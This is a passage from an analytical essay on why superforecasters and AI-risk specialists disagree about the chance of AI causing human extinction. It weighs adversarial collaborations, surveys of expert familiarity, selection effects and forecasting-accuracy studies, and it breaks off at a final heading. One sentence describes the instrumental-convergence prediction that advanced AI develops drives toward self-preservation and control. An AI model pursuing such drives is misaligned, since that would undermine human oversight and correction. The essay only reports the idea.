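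One of the two domain experts among the skeptics agreed that FRI had chosen the skeptics for their views but thought the result was still informative. The skeptics' initially low estimates could have risen by a few percentage points if debate had exposed holes in their early thinking, but that did not happen.

Another commenter objected that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and that nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. This would be a serious problem for anyone adopting the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%. It is less of a problem for Mathers, who relies on the skeptics as careful judges of an argument, though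 doing well on elections and oil prices is only indirect evidence of that ability.

The hours also leave out what people had learned before April 2023. A safety researcher with two years of full-time work would have started with roughly 3,500 hours on the subject. The figures of 80 and 31 hours therefore show who did more work during the project, not who had studied AI risk more. One forum reader suspected that even 80 hours was too little, and discounted the skeptics' reasons for expecting such a long delay before AI displaces humans. Another replied that they had probably spent hundreds of hours on the topic themselves and thought the skeptics' points were good. Hardly anyone except a specialist could meet a requirement of several thousand hours.

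Mathers's argument also applies to the concerned group. Their median was still 20% after eight weeks of debate with the skeptics, so the case for low risk also failed to persuade careful readers. FRI had chosen both groups for their existing views on the risk. The concerned group also had less exposure to the opposing case, since the assigned reading and expert sessions were meant for the skeptics. To treat only the skeptics' refusal to move as evidence, Mathers has to rely on his claim that safety researchers are more biased, which the project did not test.

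### How often adversarial collaborations change minds

How much we can infer from readers not changing their minds depends on how often people in such projects do change them when they have good reason to. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. Tetlock also worked on FRI's project. About 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

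None of the 29 said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough given the evidence. One scholar who had refereed several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified it, because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

The true rate of change may be lower still. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, so the survey left out people whose collaborations broke down in mutual irritation. It also relied on scholars' memories of their own beliefs.

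By a loose standard, FRI's participants changed their minds at least as often. Fifteen of the 22 revised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and 11 of them ended closer to the other group. Unusually, these revisions did little to narrow the gap between the groups, which was more than a hundredfold.

Most of the scholars in the survey had also run new experiments with their opponents, so they had new data to respond to. FRI's participants had only each other's arguments, some reading and the news, and most of their cruxes will not resolve until 2030. If scholars rarely give up their positions even after seeing new data, then the fact that 11 skeptics kept theirs without it is weak evidence that the arguments they heard were bad. But a critic who expected the same debate to persuade superforecasters has to explain why it would, given that most adversarial collaborations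 do not change participants' minds.

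## Whether people who know the arguments better worry more

FRI's skeptics barely changed their estimates after 80 hours, but they were 11 people whose doubts FRI already knew about. Several surveys of much larger groups have measured both how well people know the subject and how worried they are. If more engagement would have raised the superforecasters' estimates, as the effort objection holds, people who know the arguments better should generally be more worried. Most of the surveys find this, but the link is weak, and it would also appear if worry led people to study the subject.

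### What AI researchers know and what they fear

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem.

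Experts who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The link looks stronger in another comparison, where 15% of the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

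Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, could have produced much of this pattern. Most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also averaged two points higher on the familiarity scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, those differences alone would give a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity was unrelated to agreement among the other experts.

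People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but half agreed with much of what it predicts, that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The most worried experts were also slightly less familiar than others with machine-learning concepts, so a survey that measured technical knowledge instead would have found that people who knew more worried less.

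Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. He tested this more directly in one part of his survey by randomly assigning each expert one of four short passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and all four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took under five minutes. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't test the effect of weeks of study.

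*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave 5%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, and her co-authors warn that people may think about the subject a lot because they are already concerned.

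Even if thinking more caused the whole difference, it would explain little of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT. Going from 5% to 9% multiplies the odds by about 1.9, but the experts gave odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. If more thought had the same effect on superforecasters, their median would rise from 0.38% to about 0.7%.

The estimate from researchers who had thought least about AI risk also counts against the effort objection. They gave 5%, about 13 times the superforecasters' final median, so people who have barely considered the risk don't necessarily give very low numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, this group had at most discussed the subject a few times, and some could not remember thinking about it at all. The comparison is loose, because the survey counted loss of power as well as extinction, and some people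 may say 5% to mean that they can't rule something out.

The survey paper also contains a much more striking comparison, which is probably a mistake. It says that 71% of the researchers who had thought more gave over a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But the same appendix gives a median of 5% for that outcome in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. For an extremely good outcome, the appendix gives a median of 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less. Researchers who have thought more may therefore expect AI to matter more, for better or worse.

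Some skeptics may have declined to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replies to such worries that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median is still 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. This is good support for the overall 5% but weaker support for the comparison between the groups, because a skeptic who had thought about AI risk enough to object to the questions would have belonged in the group with the 9% median.

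Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of those who didn't respond stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is unlikely. If it were right, that would be nearly 1,600 people, more than the 1,113 respondents who said they had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal.

Students show a similar link. About 40% of the undergraduates in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. But students choose their classes, and a class on how to build AI systems may not cover the arguments about extinction. The ten superforecasters who called themselves AI experts when they reviewed Carlsmith's report were no more worried than the other reviewers, so technical knowledge doesn't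 seem to affect everyone's level of worry in the same way.

### An evening at Harvard

Apart from Field's test of short readings, these surveys compared different people at one time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, also surveyed the same people before and after an hour-long event about the case for worry. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

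About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The median makes the change look larger than it was, since it can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

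The people who had heard least about the subject moved most:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing beforehand. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence increased most among those who had heard only a little.

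None of the newcomers became less worried after hearing the arguments, which gives some support to critics of the superforecasters. Defenders could cite the experts, who were best placed to spot weaknesses in the case and did not become more worried. But the experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before, and hearing an argument again should not change the view of someone who has already taken it into account.

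The estimates people gave before the talk are more relevant to whether knowledge and worry go together. Beforehand, those who had heard a great deal about AI risk were not significantly more or less worried than those who had heard little. If exposure to the arguments had a large and lasting effect, those who had heard more should have arrived more worried. After the talk, people with more prior exposure tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

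But this was an unusual group of newcomers. Someone who knows little about AI risk probably needs to be worried already to spend an evening on a book with that title, while an expert might attend out of professional interest or to disagree. So even if knowledgeable people are generally more worried than others, the difference might not have shown up in this audience. The audience's starting median was also more than 100 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so we can learn little from its reactions about how people with very low starting estimates would respond.

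The study had no comparison group and only one speaker, who co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin raised objections, but nobody spent an hour arguing that the risk is low, and a persuasive skeptic might have made the same newcomers less worried. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk didn't impress them, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate its effect.

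Kestin and Soares also asked about prior exposure only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have realised how little they knew before and rated their earlier exposure lower, which would exaggerate the link between inexperience and changing one's mind. The expert result depends on two of ten self-described experts. None of the ten moved up, but the true share of such experts who would move up could still be as high as about 26%.

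### When believers become the specialists

Specialists can be far more worried than other people even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 people read an introduction to AI risk that contains no useful information about the true risk. By temperament or chance, 100 of them find it plausible and put the risk at 20%, while the other 900 put it at 0.5%. Half of the first group become specialists because the problem seems urgent to them, but only 2% of the second group do.

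So 50 specialists hold the high view and 18 hold the low one. That is about 74% with the high view, compared with 10% of the original readers. The specialists' median is 20% and the readers' is 0.5%. A survey would show that the people who knew the most were much more worried, even though nobody had learned anything about the risk.

The worried readers in this example are 25 times as likely as the others to specialise, but a weaker selection effect would still matter. If 10% of the worried readers became specialists, 36% of specialists would hold the high view, more than three times the share among all the readers.

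Now suppose instead that study does reveal the truth, and the risk really is high. Only 54 of the 1,000 readers hold the high view at first, and 68 people become specialists for unrelated reasons, such as a job offer. About four of them already hold the high view, and their studies persuade 46 more. The final survey would give exactly the same results:

| Number holding the high view | Worry leads to study | Study leads to worry |
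|---|---|---|
| Future specialists, before studying | 50 of 68 | 4 of 68 |
| Specialists, after studying | 50 of 68 | 50 of 68 |
| Everyone else | 50 of 932 | 50 of 932 |
| 100 readers picked at random, after studying | 10 | 74 |

A survey taken at the end records only the two middle rows, so it can't distinguish the two cases, however many people it covers. Researchers could distinguish them by following people from the time they first hear about AI risk and checking whether the future specialists were already worried or became worried as they learned more. They could also pick people at random to study the subject and compare them with people who didn't. Field's short readings were a tiny version of this experiment. The Harvard study followed people for about an hour, but most of them already knew something about the arguments.

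The selection can also happen in several rounds. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an essay by the economist Phil Trammell about people who investigate an unusual claim. They hear a first set of arguments, and those who aren't impressed stop there. The others raise their remaining objections, hear the replies, and decide again whether to continue. How strong an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, even if most people would reject it after hearing every argument.

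Trammell adds that believers in this position can feel very secure. Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and each reader has an independent 80% chance of accepting each step. Only 33% will accept all five, but 80% will accept whichever step a given skeptic rejects. Believers can therefore truthfully say that most readers disagree with each skeptic's objection, even though two-thirds reject the conclusion.

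One commenter, Raemon, replied that the quality of the objections matters too. He had hesitated for about four years to accept the case for AI risk because he knew clever people could make a false claim sound convincing. Reading the critics helped persuade him, because many of them did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from them, since the best potential critics may have lost interest after the first round and never replied.

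Scott Alexander and Carlsmith both found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive. A superforecaster who thinks the case for AI risk fails at an early step has little reason to answer the later ones in detail. Her written objections may then look weak to a specialist even if her doubt about the early step is sound.

### Selection among the arguments themselves

Randomly assigning people to study the arguments would not remove every kind of selection, because the available arguments are themselves selected. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argues that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments. A fair-minded newcomer who reads everything may find the case for danger stronger only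 because more people have worked on it.

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10% and mainly criticises people who put it at 80% or more. He quotes a colleague's comparison with Christian apologists, who write in defence of their faith and greatly outnumber the people who make a career of answering them. Similarly, someone who thinks AI risk is a one-in-a-million possibility will usually work on something else. The colleague thought that if such people had to spend years developing their case, it might compete much better with the specialists' arguments.

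In the most detailed reply, a MIRI employee argued that an imbalance of effort matters less than it once did, because people on both sides have debated the subject for decades. He reasoned that ten times the effort makes a big difference to who finds the tenth argument, but not much to who finds the thousandth. He thought readers can usually deal with selection by spending a little longer looking for arguments on the other side and judging them for themselves.

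Sempere answered the point about decades of debate by noting that MIRI pays people to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to rebut it. The employee cited a list he had published of reasons to worry less, but another commenter thought one list did little to offset MIRI's many warnings. Later, the employee denied that MIRI had an incentive to exaggerate. Its founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, but changed their minds when they examined the risks. The investor Peter Thiel, an early donor, stopped supporting MIRI after deciding it had become too gloomy.

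MIRI's history is good evidence that its founders did not start out looking for reasons to worry, but weaker evidence about the balance of arguments since then. The employee himself thought that people had put more effort into arguments against AI risk, but that this effort was shallower, the kind that goes into winning an office debate or writing a popular article. Sempere could accept this description, because his complaint is that few people work on the skeptical case full time.

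The employee also warned Sempere that he could find a reason to discount a specialist whichever arguments she gave. If she gives mostly arguments for danger, he can say that she has filtered out the others, and if she gives equal numbers on both sides, he can doubt that she really believes the risk is high. Sempere answered that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, and that he discounts only weaker or vaguer reasoning. This makes his position testable, but the long theoretical arguments behind many high estimates will do little to change his mind.

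An employee of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours commented that her own estimate was near 5% partly because she already gave the specialists' arguments less than full weight, out of worries like Sempere's. A reader who discounted her 5% again for the same reason would be counting Sempere's point twice.

### When optimists select themselves

Selection may also bias AI researchers towards low estimates, since, as Kestin and Soares note, someone who thinks a technology could end the world may not want to help build it. In the example with 1,000 readers, suppose that 2% of the worried ones and 10% of the others take jobs developing AI. Only two of the 92 developers will be worried, and outsiders may wrongly conclude that working closely with AI shows people it is safe.

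The MIRI employee considered this the most important selection effect, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber AI-risk specialists and are the experts most people would ask. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% in the survey Grace led, but that result can't settle the matter because both groups had chosen to work on AI.

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions unrelated to AI, so neither kind of career choice can explain their low estimates. But the way they earned it could have a similar effect. Dramatic changes are rare over the year or two that a typical tournament question covers, so tournaments tend to reward people who doubt dramatic predictions. Those people may be right about AI too, but their habit of doubt would keep their estimates low whether or not they had studied the arguments.

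## Whether more time and knowledge make forecasts more accurate

Studying the case for AI risk could make people more worried without making them better forecasters. Researchers can check whether time and knowledge improve forecasts only by using questions with known answers. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, collected hundreds of thousands of forecasts on such questions and recorded how the forecasters worked.

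### Work habits and accuracy

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's participants, who answered questions about world politics over two years. They compared people's habits and abilities with their average Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. Lower Brier scores are better, so the table reverses the signs to make positive numbers mean greater accuracy. The last column shows how often, in a randomly chosen pair, the person scoring higher on a measure would also be the better forecaster, assuming bell-curve distributions.

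| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Higher person is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 66% |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 57% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 57% |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (not significant) | 48% |

People who worked harder on each question tended to be more accurate, but people who attempted more questions did not. So the total effort someone puts into a tournament is a poor guide to the quality of any one forecast. XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, but they divided those hours among many subjects.

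Frequent updating has the strongest link with accuracy, but it probably helps much less with forecasts for 2100. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts on each question, the link disappeared. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found the same in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), which covers 515 forecasters and all four years of the project. Half the questions stayed open for less than three months, and people who kept returning to them could use the latest news. In November 2011, for example, the project asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Someone who checked again in late January knew far more than someone who answered once in November. A forecaster who revisits an estimate of extinction by 2100 every week for four months gains very little new information.

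The time people spent before forecasting is better evidence for the effort objection, because it was also linked to accuracy in first forecasts. But it explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the link shrank by more than half once Mellers and colleagues accounted for updating, ability, knowledge, training and teamwork.

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction barely moved during the XPT, and the project's data also allow two explanations. A superforecaster who stayed near 0.4% after months of argument may have started in the right place, or may have failed to respond to good arguments. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small revisions were more accurate, mainly because their first forecasts were already good. But people who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others with similar habits, even though re-entering it took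 extra work, and 65% of forecasters would have ended with better scores if their revisions had been larger.

### Effort or motivation

Forecasters who spend more time may be more accurate partly because they differ from others in other ways. Someone who loves following world politics will probably spend longer on each question, but she will probably also know more to begin with and care more about her score. Making a bored forecaster spend twice as long on the question would not give him that prior knowledge or motivation. Mellers and colleagues accept that knowledgeable people may have enjoyed the task more and so worked harder, or that working harder may have made people more knowledgeable.

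A study could separate the two by telling randomly chosen people to spend longer on their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project did not do this, but it did randomly assign some people to teams of about 15 and others to work alone. People in teams spent longer on questions before forecasting and were more accurate. The researchers estimate that the extra time accounts for about a quarter of the teams' advantage. But teammates also shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning, which could have improved their forecasts even if they had spent no longer on them.

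The project also gave randomly chosen forecasters about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Atanasov and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%, while Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) put the gain at 6% to 11% in *Developing expert political judgment*. So a little of the right work can improve forecasts. But the training taught people to look for comparable past events, work out how often they had happened and combine several sources. Superforecasters already do this well, and critics complain that they rely too much on base rates when forecasting AI extinction. More work of this kind would probably not bring them closer to the experts' figure.

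Chang and colleagues found that practice also made people more accurate, largely independently of their ability. Mellers and colleagues found that intelligence mattered less late in the tournament than early on, which may mean that practice partly made up for lower ability. But these forecasters practised on questions that soon resolved, and they saw their scores. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Mellers and colleagues cite, argue that people develop skill only where events are regular enough to learn from and where they can practise. Nobody can practise forecasting human extinction this way, so a specialist who has spent thousands of hours on AI risk has had time to learn the arguments but has never found out whether her extinction forecasts were accurate.

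Motivation may still matter for how far a superforecaster's record carries over to AI. According to a comment under *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the research consultancy Arb, the researcher David Manheim reduces superforecasters' skill to intelligence, open-mindedness and "giving a damn". If he is right, a superforecaster who thought AI extinction was a silly subject would have applied only part of her skill to it. Her good record on elections would then be weaker evidence for the accuracy of her AI forecast, however many hours she spent in the tournament.

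### What specialists gain from their knowledge

The best-known evidence against relying on specialists comes from Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which he scored professionals' forecasts of political and economic events. In his New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the predictive returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished specialists judge emerging situations better than attentive newspaper readers. How people thought mattered more than how much they knew, and the online magazine Cato Unbound describes the more successful forecasters as less sure of themselves and readier to say "maybe".

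Defenders of the superforecasters can cite this finding against demands for hundreds of hours of study. But it shows only that knowledge adds little beyond a certain point, not that people can forecast well without any. An attentive newspaper reader in 1988 had probably followed the Soviet Union for years. Many superforecasters had spent much less time reading about AI by 2022, so even a few evenings of study might have helped them.

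Tetlock thinks readers have exaggerated how badly his experts did. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, but that his book never showed specialists were no better than chance. They also report a small test of forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people the same question, and also which national borders would change.

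The team scored the answers in 2022, using a version of the Brier score on which someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Topic | Specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons had about 40% less error than the others. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage, and the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance.

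Everyone overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but the nuclear specialists overestimated it less than the others did, so they did not do better by assuming the worst. Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because it makes their profession more important. This result is a reason not to assume that AI-risk specialists must be giving inflated figures, although it concerns a different field and a much less extreme outcome.

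The specialists also worked fast. Most participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, which covered 21 countries and three periods, or about a minute per forecast. The specialists' advantage must have come from what they already knew. This supports the criticism that superforecasters knew too little about AI, but not the criticism that they spent too little time on their forecasts.

The study had only 15 nuclear specialists across both years, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred. So even an advantage that lasted 25 years may partly reflect which rare events happened to occur.

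Yagudin and his colleagues at Arb looked for studies that directly compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In an unpublished study, forecasters did about 3% better than experts. Yagudin and his colleagues also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim compared a prediction market for analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which used forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

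Arb thought expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, but gave this only 40% confidence. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the studies had not included superforecasters, and said that combining superforecasters with experts works best. There is too little evidence to justify ignoring one group on a question about AI because of the other's general reputation.

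### The first XPT results

The XPT compared both groups on the same questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

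The AI questions were an exception to this stability, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
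| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four largely reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The experts still clearly did better here, though the ratio is closer to three if we count the results as a single surprise.

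The experts may also have done better partly because they expected fast change in general. Green technology progressed more slowly than either group expected, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. These were probably different experts from the ones who knew most about AI. Still, someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have seemed well informed about AI while forecasting too low a price for green hydrogen.

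FRI also checked whether participants who did better on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. For each risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated. With at most 169 participants, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. Most of the questions also weren't about AI. Checking whether the people who best predicted AI progress gave higher estimates of AI extinction risk would be more informative, but FRI's summary doesn't report this comparison.

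In its summaries, FRI also doesn't compare the accuracy of participants who worked more with that of participants who worked less. That comparison would be the most direct test of the effort objection that the XPT could offer. FRI has already looked at whether its most active participants changed their minds, so it could probably work out how accurate they were too. A link between activity and accuracy still wouldn't show whether the work helped or whether better forecasters worked harder.

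Forecasters also underestimated AI in tournaments other than the XPT. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began running contests to forecast how well AI would do on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), skilled forecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated the results most. Machine-learning researchers made better forecasts in the second year, but the Hypermind forecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Both accounts could be right if the experts started out worse and learned faster, but the two papers may also count different people as experts.

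These contests give some support to the charge that superforecasters studied AI too little. AI had beaten forecasters' expectations by 2022, and XPT participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October that year, as Williams notes. A superforecaster who had spent an hour reading about the earlier results might have expected faster progress. But experts who worked on AI daily also underestimated its progress, so a low forecast does not show that someone didn't study the subject.

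### How superforecasters have revised their views

Superforecasters now expect much more from AI than they did even in 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. The answers come from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys of superforecasters, the public, and experts including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers.

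Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much.

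On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. FRI asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The two projects used different definitions and different people, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts.

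Good forecasters are supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes, although a critic may see this as superforecasters belatedly learning what specialists already knew. In its summary of Tetlock's book, the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists changing their minds more often after mistakes among the marks of the best experts. Specialists revise their dates too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows three researchers linked to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. All three moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025, and two of them, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Too little thought about AI cannot explain these changes.

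FRI's account of the 2026 survey includes no question about extinction, so the new forecasts don't show whether superforecasters have become more worried about it. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with about 58% of the experts. So expecting faster progress hasn't made most superforecasters pessimistic, though someone can expect AI to help most people and still see a small chance of extinction.

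The panel's experts did not spend very long on their answers either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 44 minutes per survey, about half the time one careful XPT participant spent on a single forecast. If their answers deserve extra weight, it is because of what the experts already knew, as with Tetlock's nuclear specialists.

### From errors about progress to extinction by 2100

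A superforecaster who expects AGI too late will usually put the risk from it by 2100 too low. In the survey after the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This suggests that most of the disagreement would remain even if both groups became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else. The experts' estimate would then be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

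A critic can reply that superforecasters' mistake about progress may come from a habit of doubting dramatic change, which would also lower their estimates of what AGI would do. This is plausible, but the skeptics in FRI's 2023 debate expected highly capable AI by 2100 almost as confidently as the concerned group, and still put the chance of catastrophe near one in 1,000. Their doubts about extinction therefore did not depend on thinking that AI would stay weak.

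Tetlock's long-range study also gives the critic some support. Accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast over time on questions about borders, where specialists had no advantage, as on questions about nuclear weapons, where they had one. If that pattern is general, the experts' better short-run forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them somewhat more on later progress too. But the pattern comes from two topics and a few dozen people, and both topics concerned events that had happened before. It is also hard to check against old long-range forecasts, because many are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found.

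Superforecasters' defenders should also be careful about dismissing short-run mistakes. In the book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins notes that some of the least accurate experts said the questions covered too short a period. They argued that they had understood the long-run trends and that events would eventually prove them right. A superforecaster who missed the pace of AI progress, or a specialist whose near-term warnings failed, makes a similar argument when asking to be trusted about 2100.

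The defence is fair only if the short-run question tests something different from the long-run one. Forecasts of mathematics test scores show how well people understood the pace of AI progress, but they don't test whether people can keep control of powerful systems. Some of the XPT's next results will have the same limitation. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the experts will have been much closer on timing, but people will still disagree about how likely AGI is to cause extinction.

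## Whether long engagement produces conviction instead of accuracy

Someone who has studied AI risk for ten years has never had an extinction forecast scored, so her confidence could have grown without her accuracy improving. Those who argue that long engagement produces conviction instead of accuracy think this is common among specialists. Psychologists have tested parts of that claim since the 1960s, though mostly on judgments about patients, sports and politics.

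### More information and more confidence

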